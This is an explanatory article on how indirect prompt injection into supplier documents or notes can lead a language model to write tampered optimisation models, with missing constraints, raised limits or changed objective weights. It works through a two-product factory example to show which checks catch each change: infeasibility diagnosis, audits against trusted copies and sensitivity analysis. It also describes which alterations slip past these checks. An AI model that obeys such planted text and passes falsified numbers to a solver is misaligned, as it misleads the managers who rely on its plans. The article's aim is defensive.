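# Removed constraints, raised limits and altered objectives in tampered optimisation models: which checks catch which changes

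## How language models write optimisation models, and how the results are checked

Mathematical optimisation is the use of mathematics to find the best plan within a set of limits. Companies and utilities use it to schedule production, route vehicles and decide which power stations to run. Traditionally, a specialist turned a written description of the problem into formulas, and a program called a solver searched for the best plan. Since about 2023, researchers have been using large language models to write the formulas, and some tools now take a manager's description and return a finished plan.

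Someone who can alter the text that the language model reads may cause it to write a slightly different optimisation problem, in which a constraint is missing, a limit is too high or the goal has different weights. The solver then finds the best plan for the altered problem and correctly reports it as optimal, because "optimal" refers only to the problem the solver received. Whether anyone notices the change depends on which checks follow and where their information comes from.

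### A factory with two products

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of quantities, subject to linear limits on them. For example, a factory makes x units of one product and y units of another each week. The first earns 40 per unit and the second earns 30. Each unit of the first takes two hours of labour and each unit of the second takes one, and the factory has 100 hours. Each unit of either product uses one kilogram of a material, and 80 kilograms arrive. A machine limits the first product to 40 units.

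```
maximise    40x + 30y
subject to  2x + y ≤ 100    (labour)
             x + y ≤ 80     (material)
             x     ≤ 40     (cap)
             x, y  ≥ 0
```

The first line is the objective and the others are constraints. A plan that satisfies every constraint is feasible, and a model is infeasible if no plan is feasible. The best value here must occur at one of the five corners of the feasible region. Making nothing earns 0, and the plans (40, 0), (40, 20) and (0, 80) earn 1,600, 2,200 and 2,400. The best plan is x = 20, y = 60, which earns 2,600.

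That plan uses all 100 hours and all 80 kilograms, so labour and material are binding constraints. The cap has 20 units of slack. With one more hour of labour, the best plan becomes (21, 59) and earns 2,610, so the shadow price of labour (the change in the optimal value per unit change in a limit) is 10. With one more kilogram of material instead, the best plan becomes (19, 62) and earns 2,620, so the shadow price of material is 20. Raising the cap changes nothing, so its shadow price is 0. Each shadow price holds only while its limit stays within an allowable range, which for labour is 80 to 120 hours. An objective weight also has an allowable range, within which the best plan stays the same.

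Shadow prices also give a proof that 2,600 cannot be beaten. Multiply the labour constraint by 10 and the material constraint by 20, and add them:

10(2x + y) + 20(x + y) = 40x + 30y ≤ 1,000 + 1,600 = 2,600.

Multipliers like these form a dual certificate, which anyone can check without trusting the solver. But the certificate proves the ceiling only for the numbers in the model. If the model had a different labour limit, an equally valid certificate would prove a different ceiling.

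Suppose the factory makes 80 units of the second product and none of the first. This plan is feasible and earns 2,400, which is 200 less than the most the factory could earn. This shortfall is called the plan's regret.

An integer program is a linear program in which some quantities must be whole numbers, often yes-or-no decisions such as whether to open a depot. Requiring whole units in the factory would not change the best plan, which is already whole. In general, though, the argument above no longer holds, because multipliers on the constraints still give a ceiling, but often one that no whole-number plan reaches.

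### From description to plan

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard method to a 2024 system called OptiMUS. A language model takes a description in ordinary prose, writes a mathematical formulation, and then turns the formulation into solver code. The code runs, and any error messages go back to the language model for another try. For the factory, this means finding the figure 100 in a shift roster, recognising it as an upper limit on 2x + y, and writing that inequality in a form the solver accepts. A mistake at any of these steps results in a wrong line in the program.

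Managers with commercial problems rarely supply a complete description with all its numbers. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes an open-source tool built for this situation. A language-model agent interviews the user until the objective, decisions and constraints are clear. Another agent works out which data tables the model needs and asks for them. A third writes a script to derive whatever the tables lack, such as distances from coordinates. The tool then generates the solver code and runs the solver, and a final agent explains the plan in plain English.

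At the end of the interview, the user receives a summary of the objective, variables, constraints and parameters, and can correct it. If a constraint had disappeared by then, there is a fair chance that the system would miss the omission and the user would notice it. The data tables arrive after this review, and the tool checks them only for completeness and consistency, so a wrong limit can pass. The retry loop starts only when the solver returns an error or finds the model infeasible or unbounded (meaning the objective can improve without limit). An optimal result goes straight to the agent that writes the report.

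When code runs without errors but encodes the wrong problem, error feedback doesn't reveal the mistake. Peran and colleagues call this silent formulation failure. They cite an estimate that error feedback helps only with the 21 to 31 per cent of failures that are pure coding errors.

Most research on such failures concerns honest mistakes. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) define correctness as agreement among the description, the symbolic model and the solver code, and sort disagreements into 83 types, 31 of them in the constraints. For example, "exactly two" may become "at most two", or a constraint that does not bind may be omitted, which leaves the optimal value unchanged. An attacker's change can produce the same faulty program as an honest mistake, so much of this work also applies to tampering. The important difference is that an attacker may have corrupted the original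 description, which stays intact after an honest mistake and which a checker could otherwise consult.

The true model is the program that correctly encodes the user's request. The tampered model is the program the solver solves after someone has caused an alteration.

### Where outside text gets in

Prompt injection is the insertion of text into a language model's input to make the model depart from its user's request. It works because current models "do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text" (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Ordinary programs have isolated interfaces for different inputs, whereas a language-model agent keeps everything in a single context, with separators between the parts (*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 2026). In a direct injection the attacker types the text into the system, and in an indirect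 one the attacker plants it in a document, web page or database record that the system later reads. Indirect injection is the more likely threat to a planning tool, because the tool's user presumably wants a good plan.

The manager types the request, but the factory's numbers might come from other sources. The 80 kilograms of material might come from a supplier's delivery document, and the cap on the first product from a maintenance note that a search tool fetched from the company's files. The supplier has no authority over the factory's plan, and not everyone who can edit a maintenance note has that authority either. Yet the language model may receive their text along with the manager's request when it writes the constraints. This arrangement is not unusual. *OR-License* (2026) evaluates agents on 31 real planning cases from ten industrial settings, and the agents work from the clients'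 original materials.

*AgentSys* (2026) uses the term "data-flow manipulation" for attacks in which injected text corrupts the data an agent relies on and so alters the arguments the agent passes to a tool. For example, the agent may correctly call a solver for its intended purpose but pass it the wrong labour limit.

The nearest experiment is on industrial paperwork. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five language models on converting documents such as supplier quotes, safety data sheets and maintenance logs into structured records, with instructions planted either in the document or at the end of the prompt. The planted instructions succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 attempts, with a rate of 57.0 per cent for those hidden in the document and 73.2 per cent for those in the prompt. Instructions to falsify a value succeeded in 74 to 97 per cent of trials,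 depending on the task, while instructions to suppress information succeeded in 27 to 78 per cent. Against the most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, the instructions succeeded in only 10.7 per cent of trials overall but in 45 per cent of the falsification trials.

Raising a limit resembles falsification and dropping a constraint resembles suppression, though only loosely. If the comparison holds, limits would be easier to tamper with. Three of the five models were small open ones with seven or eight billion parameters, much weaker than the best current systems. The documents were synthetic, and Watson and colleagues counted a success whenever a known marker of the attack appeared in the output, without judging the rest of the record. Their explanation for the gap between falsification and suppression is still plausible. They suggest that an instruction to correct a figure resembles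 a legitimate user's request, while an instruction to ignore the task does not.

Prompt injection may be more likely to succeed in long documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model trained to resist injection. Almost no attacks had succeeded against it on earlier benchmarks with short inputs, but one standard attack succeeded every time on long synthetic research papers. Supplier contracts and technical specifications can easily be that long.

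Injected text can also do damage after the solver has finished. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, attacked only the step in which a language model explains the solver's result. Their solvers answered yes-or-no questions in logic. Injected text could reverse the conclusion the user read, sometimes even when the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly. A certificate shows that the solver's verdict on a formula is correct, but not that the problem was translated into that formula correctly or that the model's explanation is accurate.

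### Three alterations

Removing a constraint deletes a line of the program. The factory's material constraint, for example, might be missing from both the written formulation and the code, or only from the code. Raising a limit keeps the line but increases the number on its right-hand side. Reweighting the objective keeps the constraints the same and changes the 40 or the 30 in the objective.

None of these changes makes the program malformed. They also share a mathematical property that shapes everything about their detection: every plan that was feasible before the change is still feasible after it. Removing a constraint or raising an upper limit can only enlarge the set of feasible plans, and reweighting leaves the set as it was. (Lowering a limit would shrink it, and is a different kind of attack.)

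*Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "constraint injection" for a way of testing vehicle routing models, which is unrelated to prompt injection.

### Three checks, and what each one needs

An infeasibility check tests whether the solver found any plan and, if it did not, diagnoses the conflict. Suppose the factory had also promised customers at least 90 units in total. That promise contradicts the material constraint, and solvers can identify a small set of constraints that cannot all hold. The check needs only the model, so it is easy to run but limited in what it can find. If an attacker removed the material constraint, the contradiction would disappear and the solver would return a plan for 100 units of the second product, although the factory has material for only 80.

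An infeasibility check catches an error only if the error makes the model's constraints contradict each other. *OptiRepair* (2026) uses supply-chain linear programs with deliberate errors as test cases. It tightens each model with extra operational limits before planting an error, because the slack in an ordinary linear program would otherwise absorb the error and leave the model feasible. An infeasible model can also be a faithful one, since users sometimes ask for the impossible. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026), on repairing faulty formulations, treats an infeasible status as an execution result and not as evidence of an unfaithful model.

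A solution audit tests the proposed plan against separately held constraints and objective weights. In the factory example, the plan's labour use is 2 × 20 + 60 = 100, which is within the limit. The auditor must take that limit from a trusted reference, a copy of the requirements or numbers that the attacker could not alter. An auditor who reads it from the tampered model will approve whatever the solver produced, because the solver has already enforced that constraint. The auditor also needs the true weights to judge the plan's value. To judge whether a better plan existed, the auditor must solve the true model or have a dual certificate built from trusted numbers.

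Benchmarks have this separation built in. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 107 planning tasks and uses hidden validators to test each submission for broken constraints and for the quality of its objective value. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a solution can pass the checks an agent wrote for itself and still violate the task's constraints. A company has a hidden validator only if somebody builds one and keeps it separate from the documents given to the language model. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less work, in which language models translate the formulation and the solution back into words and compare them with the original description. This can expose a forgotten constraint if the description still mentions it or the type of problem implies it.

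Sensitivity analysis studies how the optimum responds when the model's numbers change. It can be done by reading off shadow prices and allowable ranges, or by solving the model again with different inputs. To detect tampering this way, the reader needs an expectation formed independently of the model. For example, a manager who knows that material is scarce should be surprised by a shadow price of zero on material. Someone without that knowledge would have no reason to suspect the result, because it accurately describes the tampered model.

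The factory's cap is slack in the true model, so its shadow price is zero, just as it would be if the cap were missing. One way to tell a slack constraint from a missing one is to tighten its limit until it should bind. Setting the cap to 10 in the input data lowers the true optimum from 2,600 to 2,500. If the code has lost the cap, the value stays at 2,600. The test is a good one, but whoever runs it must already know that there should be a cap.

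### What "undetected" can mean

People use "undetected" for at least three situations, so a claim that an alteration goes undetected is hard to assess without knowing which situation it refers to.

The weakest sense is that the solver ran and returned an optimal plan. Many pipelines test for little else.

A stronger sense is that the plan looks plausible to the person who receives it. Attackers have reason to aim for this, and it may also make the injection more likely to succeed. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared injections that seek an obviously unrelated output with injections that seek a nearly correct one, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. A production plan with one wrong limit is a target of the second kind. On ordinary language tasks, the nearly correct targets had higher success rates for all seven models, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage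 points. One of the seven had been specially trained against injection. At least one of three attempts against it succeeded in 3.2 per cent of cases with the unrelated targets and in 36.7 per cent with the nearly correct ones.

Passing an audit is the strongest sense in which a plan can be checked, but the result still depends on what the auditor could see. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, studied a commercial decision service that answers questions about facts extracted from a record. They left the service unchanged but altered the facts before it received them, for instance by moving a credential's expiry date. The service answered correctly for the altered facts, and so wrongly approved all six targeted applicants. Comparing the facts with the protected source record stopped all six approvals but also rejected three of 36 faithful extractions. In a companion test, the attacker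 reused a genuine answer from before the record changed. An auditor who saw only that exchange accepted all 12 wrong decisions, while an auditor with the full trail accepted none. The samples are tiny and the cases artificial, so the rates mean little, but the mechanism applies directly to a solver that correctly solves a model containing the wrong numbers.

Audits also differ in what they check. An audit of the constraints alone will pass the factory plan with 80 units of the second product and none of the first, because that plan breaks no constraint. Someone will find the lost 200 only by comparing the plan's value with the 2,600 that was available.

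### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have injected text into a text-to-solver pipeline and measured which alterations reach the final plan. The closest studies each cover only part of this. Watson and colleagues attack the extraction of values but have no solver downstream. Huang and Deng use a solver but keep the formulation fixed. Dong and colleagues follow altered facts through to a decision, but they assume the attacker already controls the extraction step, and the decision involves no optimisation.

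Claims about tampered optimisation models therefore rest on three other kinds of evidence. The first is worked mathematics, which gives exact answers for the small models one works through. The second is tests on correct models into which researchers have put one known error, often called mutants, to see whether a detector finds it. The OptArgus benchmark contains 1,266 such cases, and *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) adds proofs about which corruptions its tests can and cannot detect. The third is research on attacks against optimisation systems without language models, such as power dispatch with falsified line ratings.

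This evidence concerns whether a check catches an alteration that is already in the model. The injection studies measure how often attacks succeed, but only on other tasks, so they don't show how often an attacker could insert such an alteration. Multiplying their success rates by the miss rates of the checks would give a poor estimate of the risk, because researchers plant errors to cover a range of types, while an attacker would look for one that the checks in place are likely to miss.

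## A factory plan with a constraint removed

Suppose someone has caused the labour constraint to disappear from the factory's program, and everything else in it is correct:

```
maximise    40x + 30y
subject to   x + y ≤ 80     (material)
             x     ≤ 40     (cap)
             x, y  ≥ 0
```

The solver returns x = 40, y = 40, worth 2,800, with the status "optimal". The plan needs 2 × 40 + 40 = 120 hours of labour, but the factory has only 100. The shadow price of material rises from 20 to 30, and that of the cap from 0 to 10. These prices are correct for the program the solver received, and they prove that no plan it allows can be worth more than 2,800, because 40x + 30y = 30(x + y) + 10x ≤ 2,400 + 400 = 2,800.

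Language models often leave out constraints without being told to. The Opt-Verifier paper by Liu and colleagues reports that missing constraints made up 37.3 per cent of errors on one set of word problems and 20.0 per cent on another.

### Why no conflict appears

F is the set of plans that satisfy every constraint of the true model, and F′ is the set that remains feasible after the removal. Every plan in F also satisfies the remaining constraints, so it is in F′ too. Removing a constraint therefore cannot make a feasible model infeasible. In the program above, for example, the true optimum of 20 and 60 is still feasible. The argument does not depend on linearity, so it also covers integer programs, and it works for any number of removals.

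Like removing a constraint, raising a limit keeps every feasible plan feasible, because a plan that uses at most 100 hours also uses at most 120. Reweighting the objective does not change the constraints. If the true model would pass an infeasibility check, it will therefore still pass after any of these three alterations.

A problem with a larger feasible set, and an objective at least as good on the original plans, is called a relaxation. Solvers create relaxations on purpose, because they are often easier to solve and their optimum limits how good the true one can be. Bricker (2000), in *Relaxations*, lists dropping constraints among the common kinds and notes that if a relaxation is infeasible, the original problem is infeasible too. So if a model with a removed constraint comes back infeasible, the user had asked for the impossible in the first place. (All this assumes exact arithmetic.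 Gurobi, which makes a widely used commercial solver, warns that a model on the very edge of feasibility can come out either way, depending on numerical tolerances.)

A feasible status is weak evidence that an optimisation model is correct, even when nobody has tampered with it. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on retail planning problems with many interacting constraints. The language models' programs produced a feasible plan up to 91.1 per cent of the time, but only 0.5 per cent of the formulations were correct.

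### What an infeasibility diagnosis looks for

When no plan satisfies every constraint, a solver can search for an irreducible infeasible subsystem, or IIS. This is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, although the rest could if any one were dropped. Gurobi points out that the same model may contain another IIS with fewer constraints, so an IIS is not always the smallest conflicting set, though people often describe it that way.

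Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, describes a simple method called the deletion filter. It drops each constraint in turn and tests whether the rest are feasible. If they are, the constraint goes back; if not, it stays out. Take the true factory model with the added promise of at least 90 units:

- Without labour, the rest still conflict, so labour stays out.
- Without material, the rest are feasible, so material goes back.
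- Without the cap, the rest still conflict, so the cap stays out.
- Without the promise, only material remains, which is feasible, so the promise goes back.

What remains is the material limit and the promise, which is the real conflict.

The filter only works on an infeasible model. The factory program is feasible without its labour row, so the filter would put every constraint back and return the whole model, which is uninformative. Gurobi's routine instead stops with the error "Cannot compute IIS on a feasible model". The open-source solver SCIP can look for the smallest number of constraints to relax to make a model feasible, but that number is zero if the model is already feasible.

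Removing a constraint can hide the fact that the true model is infeasible. If the factory has promised 90 units, deleting the material row makes the model feasible. Deleting the labour row does not, because the material limit and the promise still conflict. A removal makes an infeasible model feasible exactly when the removed constraint belongs to every IIS. This may be the most harmful kind of removal, because the model returns a plan when the correct answer is that none exists and the manager must break a promise or buy more material.

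Automatic repair can do the same damage without an attacker. The agents in *OptiRepair* may drop a constraint to resolve a conflict, and the first phase of the repair succeeds as soon as the solver reports an optimal plan. A second phase tests whether the plan makes sense for a supply chain, and about one in four feasible repairs fails that test. The benchmark's ten kinds of planted error include no removed constraints, and its capacity error sets capacity too low, not too high. Only the cost error leaves the model feasible. Success at repairing these models is therefore poor evidence that a tool would detect a removed constraint, a raised limit or an altered objective.

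### When the model becomes unbounded

Removing both the labour and material rows also leaves the second product without a limit, so the solver reports that the model is unbounded. Removing only one of them does not make the model unbounded, because the other still limits both products.

*Misbehaving Mathematical Programs*, a manuscript by McCarl from the 1990s, describes a farm model that also became unbounded only because two errors were present together. The limit on rented land was missing, and the price of cattle was entered in cents instead of dollars. Correcting the units alone would have made the model bounded but left the land limit missing. To find the cause, McCarl puts a very large upper bound on every profitable activity, solves the model again and looks for absurdly large values. In this example, the farm's cattle, crops and rented land had such values.

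*Optimization Tradecraft* (Brown and Rosenthal, 2008) advises modellers to put realistic bounds on every decision from the start. This is generally good practice, but it also prevents the solver from reporting the problem as unbounded when constraints are missing. If the factory's program had a bound of 500 on the second product and lost both rows, the solver would return a plan for 500 units with the status "optimal". Somebody would probably notice 500 units, but the closer the bound is to normal production, the less likely that becomes.

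### Why an audit catches a profitable removal

If removing a constraint improves the optimal value, every optimal plan of the tampered model violates that constraint. An optimal plan that satisfied it would be feasible in the true model, because it already satisfies all the other constraints. It would then be worth more than the true optimum, which is impossible.

The factory plan of 40 and 40, with its 120 hours, is one example of this. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing faulty models, gives a whole-number example. A manufacturer makes x motors and assembles y machines. Each machine needs a motor, but the model lacks the constraint x ≥ y. It maximises 2x + 5y subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4. The solver recommends three machines and no motors, worth 15, whereas the best plan with enough motors is two of each, worth 14.

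An auditor with a separate copy of the constraints will therefore catch every removal that improves the value, even when several constraints are missing, because the plan will violate at least one of them. The auditor doesn't need to solve anything or know the objective weights. Bricker gives the other half of the result, that the optimum of a relaxation is also optimal in the original problem if it is feasible there and has the same value. So when removal is the only alteration, a plan that passes the audit has no regret.

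For a linear program, the size of the gain also says something about the size of the violation. Take any plan that respects the material limit and uses u hours of labour. The multipliers from the true model give

40x + 30y = 10(2x + y) + 20(x + y) ≤ 10u + 1,600 = 2,600 + 10(u − 100).

An extra 200 in value thus needs at least 20 hours that the factory doesn't have. In general, the gain is at most the true shadow price times the overrun. Auditors can use this bound to set tolerances. Here, an audit that ignores overruns of up to half an hour can miss at most 5 of false value.

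A trusted copy also makes it possible to use the infeasibility diagnosis. *Seemingly unlogical result*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum, recommends putting the optimum of one model into the other and computing an IIS when two models give different results. Fixing x = 40 and y = 40 in the true factory model makes it infeasible, and the IIS contains those two values and the labour limit. Requiring the true model to earn at least 2,800 also makes it infeasible, but the IIS then contains both the labour and material limits, so it identifies the missing constraint less precisely.

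People sometimes audit a plan without a written copy. Anyone in the motor factory will see that three machines need three motors, and will correct the plan. TACIT uses a history of such corrections to work out what the model lacks, and recovered the right formulation, or one that leads to the same decisions, in 78.9 per cent of 38 test scenarios. A single correction is ambiguous, because different objective weights could also explain why the user preferred two of each. The history also takes time to build up, and the model keeps producing faulty plans in the meantime.

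### A value that is too good

Hexaly's *Debugging a model*, a help page for another commercial solver, lists an objective "too good to be correct" among the signs of a design error. Removing a constraint can only improve the optimal value or leave it unchanged, so a surprisingly good result is the natural warning sign. However, this check works only if someone notices that the result is too good. The factory's 2,800 is 7.7 per cent above the true optimum, which could easily pass for a good week in a business whose orders and prices change every week. Lian and colleagues point out that an objective value gives no information about missing parts unless there is a reference value to compare it with.

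Checking a result against a trusted upper bound is more reliable than relying on someone to notice that it looks too high. Anyone who has the multipliers 10 and 20 and the true limits can calculate that no plan earns more than 2,600, and can immediately reject a result of 2,800.

The shadow prices are another clue. McCarl considers infeasible and unbounded models the easy cases, because the solver reports that something is wrong. For the harder case of an optimal but unrealistic plan, McCarl recommends writing a budget for each product by multiplying the amount of each resource it uses by that resource's shadow price. For a product that the plan makes, these charges add up to its earnings.

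| Charge per unit | First product, true model | Second product, true model | First product, labour removed | Second product, labour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2 × 10 = 20 | 1 × 10 = 10 | no entry | no entry |
| Material | 1 × 20 = 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 1 × 30 = 30 | 1 × 30 = 30 |
| Cap | 0 | no entry | 1 × 10 = 10 | no entry |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

The totals agree in both models, so comparing them does not detect the removed constraint. But a production manager who reads the last two columns might well ask why labour is missing from the budget. It seems better to ask a manager about that than about whether 30 is a reasonable shadow price for material.

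### When the value stays the same

Sometimes removing a constraint leaves the optimal value unchanged but allows new plans to reach it. Suppose the first product earned 60 instead of 40, and the cap were removed. The true optimum would be 3,000, which both (20, 60) and (40, 20) achieve. Without the cap, (50, 0) is also worth 3,000, and the solver might return any of the tied plans. If it returns (50, 0), the plan exceeds the cap by 10 units, which an audit of the constraints would catch but a check of the optimal value would not. The audit would correctly pass (20, 60), because that plan is optimal in the true model.

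Removing the cap does not change the plan at the original prices, though it could at others. The solver still returns 20 and 60, worth 2,600, and the shadow prices of labour and material are still 10 and 20. An audit of the plan would not reveal the removal, because the plan is correct.

The removal starts to affect the plan when the data change. With L hours of labour, for L between 80 and 160, the model without a cap makes L − 80 units of the first product, which exceeds the cap of 40 once L passes 120. At 140 hours it recommends 60 units of the first product and 20 of the second, worth 3,000, while the true optimum is 40 of each, worth 2,800. Above 120 hours, the removal raises the reported value above the true optimum, so an audit will catch it if someone audits every plan and not just the first few after installation. The old multipliers don't expose the error at 140 hours, because they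 give a ceiling of 10 × 140 + 20 × 80 = 3,000, which equals the false value. Proving the true ceiling of 2,800 requires new multipliers of 30 on material and 10 on the cap. A change in prices can also make the removal affect the plan. If the first product earned 70, the model without a cap would recommend 50 units of it and none of the second.

Deleting a constraint often leaves the optimal value unchanged, at least in small problems. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* reports that 42 per cent of 846 models, each made by deleting a constraint from a correct model, kept the correct optimal value. In the OptArgus tests, Li and colleagues examined programs that language models had written and that gave the reference optimal value. Up to 31.1 per cent of these programs, depending on the language model, still contained an error of some kind.

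### Finding a dormant removal early

A dormant removal still changes the sensitivity report. In the true model, the shadow price of labour holds from 80 hours to 120, where the cap starts to bind. Without the cap, it holds from 80 to 160. The range for material also widens, from 60–100 kilograms to 50–100. The ranges for the objective weights stay the same, since they depend only on the binding constraints. These ranges are easy to calculate, but few managers will remember that the labour range used to end at 120.

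Solving the model again with different data is more practical. Brown and Rosenthal call classical sensitivity analysis "bunk" for real decisions and recommend solving many variations of a model instead, which takes little computing time with modern solvers. *ORGEval* (2025) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a language model added a wrong constraint. With one set of data, the correct and faulty models both recommend 40 vehicles, for revenue of $2,000. When production capacity is larger, the correct model recommends 100 vehicles, but the faulty one still recommends 40. In the factory plan, a run with 140 hours of labour would expose the missing cap, while runs with 90, 100 and 110 hours would all look normal.

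Lian and colleagues automate the test of tightening a single limit until it should bind. They multiply a capacity by 0.001 and treat the constraint as probably missing if the optimal value changes by less than 5 per cent. Changes between 5 and 30 per cent count as uncertain. In the correct factory model, a cap of 0.04 units lowers the optimal value from 2,600 to about 2,400, a change of 7.7 per cent, so the test would classify a constraint that is present as uncertain. A language model extracts the list of constraints to test from the problem description.

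With a trusted list, a dormant removal can be found before solving anything. The simplest check is to count the rows. The factory program should have three, and the tampered one has two, whether or not the missing constraint binds. However, a correct program may also have only two rows, because a modeller can write the cap as a bound on x, which solvers store separately from the rows. In a larger model, one sentence such as "never exceed the warehouse's capacity" becomes a row for every week, so the right count depends on the data. Counting also fails to detect a change that removes one row and adds a redundant one.

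A list of named constraints avoids some of these problems, because the checker looks for "labour", "material" and "cap" individually and can accept a cap in either form. *Falsification-Based Verification* describes a stricter method, which gives every number in the description an identifier and requires the model to refer to numbers only by identifier. Before the solver runs, software rejects any model that leaves out a declared number. Identifiers matter even in the small factory, where 40 is both the cap and the first product's earnings. A check that searched the tampered program for "40" would find it in the objective and wrongly report that the cap was present.

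Both kinds of list can contain only what somebody declared, so they would have missed the unwritten requirements that Bouscary and colleagues built TACIT for. A list of names also shows only that a constraint exists, so a row named "labour" with a limit of 120 hours would pass.

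## A factory plan with a limit raised

This time the factory's program keeps all three constraints, but someone has caused the labour limit to read 105 instead of 100:

```
maximise    40x + 30y
subject to  2x + y ≤ 105    (labour)
             x + y ≤ 80     (material)
             x     ≤ 40     (cap)
             x, y  ≥ 0
```

The solver returns x = 25, y = 55, worth 2,650. This plan needs 2 × 25 + 55 = 105 hours, five more than the factory has. An audit against a trusted limit of 100 hours rejects the plan because it exceeds that limit. The audit catches the profitable removal of a constraint for the same reason: the resulting plan violates the original constraint.

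### What the sensitivity report shows

JuMP's *Sensitivity analysis of a linear program*, a tutorial for an open-source modelling package, builds a table of each constraint's limit, slack, shadow price and allowable range, with the range given as an allowed decrease and increase. For the factory it would look like this, with an arrow wherever the tampering changes an entry:

| Constraint | Limit | Slack | Shadow price | Allowed decrease | Allowed increase |
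|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 100 → 105 | 0 | 10 | 20 → 25 | 20 → 15 |
| Material | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 → 15 | 20 → 25 |
| Cap | 40 | 20 → 15 | 0 | 20 → 15 | no limit |

The shadow prices are the same in both models. Removing the labour constraint deleted its entry from McCarl's budget for each product, but raising the limit leaves the budget identical to the true one. The slack and the ranges do change, but only someone who remembered the old figures would notice. Some reports show even fewer changes. Gurobi's *SARHSUp* attribute gives the highest limit at which the current solution structure stays optimal, rather than the distance from the current limit, and for labour that is 120 hours in both models.

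A fuller analysis would not help much either. *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS* (Dimény and Koltai, 2020) recommends calculating the optimal value at every feasible setting of a limit, so that managers can see what happens outside the current range. For labour, the true and tampered models produce the same curve of optimal values, because the curve depends on everything in the model except the current labour limit. The tampering only moves the point on the curve that represents this week's plan.

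### Why the gain cannot accelerate

Averaging the best plans for two different labour limits gives a plan that respects the material limit and the cap, and uses no more labour than the average of the two limits. Its value is the average of the two best values, so the best value at the halfway limit is at least that high. The curve of best value against the labour limit is therefore concave, which means that its slope never increases as the limit rises. Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, gives the general result and adds that the curve consists of straight pieces.

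In the factory, an extra hour of labour is worth 30 up to 80 hours, 10 between 80 and 120 hours, and nothing after that. If an attacker raises the limit from 100 to L, the apparent gain is exactly 10 × (L − 100) while L is within the allowable range. Beyond that range, the gain is at most 10 × (L − 100).

The multipliers from the true model give the same ceiling when several limits rise together. If labour rises by a hours and material by b kilograms, then

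40x + 30y ≤ 10(100 + a) + 20(80 + b) = 2,600 + 10a + 20b.

AIMMS (2018) warns in its modelling guide that shadow prices are valid for only one change at a time. That is true of the exact effect, but the ceiling holds for any combination of changes. For example, raising the cap alone adds nothing, and raising labour alone to 140 hours gives 2,800. Raising labour to 140 hours and the cap to 60 gives 3,000, exactly what the formula allows.

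The averaging argument fails for integer programs, because the average of two whole-number plans may not be a whole-number plan. Raising a limit by one more unit can then be worth more than raising it by the unit before.

### From a small raise to a removal

At 110 hours the tampered plan is 30 and 50, worth 2,700. At 120 hours it is 40 and 40, worth 2,800, the same plan the solver returned when the labour constraint was missing. Raising the limit further doesn't change the plan, because the cap and the material limit now determine it. Raising a limit far enough therefore has the same effect as removing the constraint, and in the factory a rise of 20 per cent is enough.

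A limit must rise further in some models than in others before it has the same effect as no limit. AIMMS uses the example of a company that makes two kinds of potato chips and has 330 minutes of packing time. The best plan earns $190, and another minute of packing is worth about 33 cents. Packing time stops limiting profit at 480 minutes, 45 per cent above the original limit. The company then makes only plain chips and earns $240.

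An attacker who wants both a large effect and a plausible number has to compromise. A labour limit of 102 hours would look normal in most weeks, but it changes the plan by only two units of each product and raises the reported value by 20. A limit of 120 changes the plan by 20 units of each, but someone who knows the workforce may well question it. Above 120, the report also starts to resemble the one for a removed constraint, with a shadow price of zero on labour. The constraint shows unused hours, which is odd in a factory that is always short of labour.

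How far the limits can change before the shadow prices do also depends on the model. Wendell and Chen (2010), in *Tolerance Sensitivity Analysis*, review a method that finds the largest percentage by which several numbers can vary independently without changing the structure of the optimal solution. For the factory's three limits, it is 9.1 per cent. Any combination of smaller changes leaves the prices at 10 and 20, so someone who watches only the prices will miss all of them. Wendell and Chen note that in larger models the percentage is often close to zero. Small tampering might then change the shadow prices, but so would small legitimate revisions, so a changed price would be weak evidence of tampering.

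### When shadow prices are not unique

At exactly 120 hours, the plan of 40 and 40 meets all three limits with no slack, although two would be enough to determine it. Such an optimal solution is called degenerate, and its shadow prices need not be unique. The solver may report 10 for labour, 20 for material and 0 for the cap, as in the true model, or 0, 30 and 10, as in the model without a labour constraint. Either set proves that no plan can beat 2,800.

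Ho resolves the ambiguity by giving each limit two prices, one for an increase and one for a decrease. With 121 hours the factory still earns 2,800, so the price for an increase is 0. With 119 hours it earns 2,790, so the price for a decrease is 10. In an ordinary report, the warning sign is an allowed increase or decrease of zero. If the solver still prints a price of 10 for labour at 120 hours, it also prints an allowed increase of zero. Apart from the other ranges and the slack, this may be the only trace of the tampering in the sensitivity report.

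Degenerate solutions are also common in untampered models. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a page in the manual for MOSEK, another commercial solver, works through a transport problem in which the first plant can supply 400 units. The sensitivity report gives the plant's capacity a shadow price of 3 and an allowed increase of zero. Solving the problem again with a capacity of 401 lowers the cost by only 1. MOSEK warns that its method takes little computation but can give misleading results, and Koltai and Tatay (2011) say in *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy* that most software has this problem.

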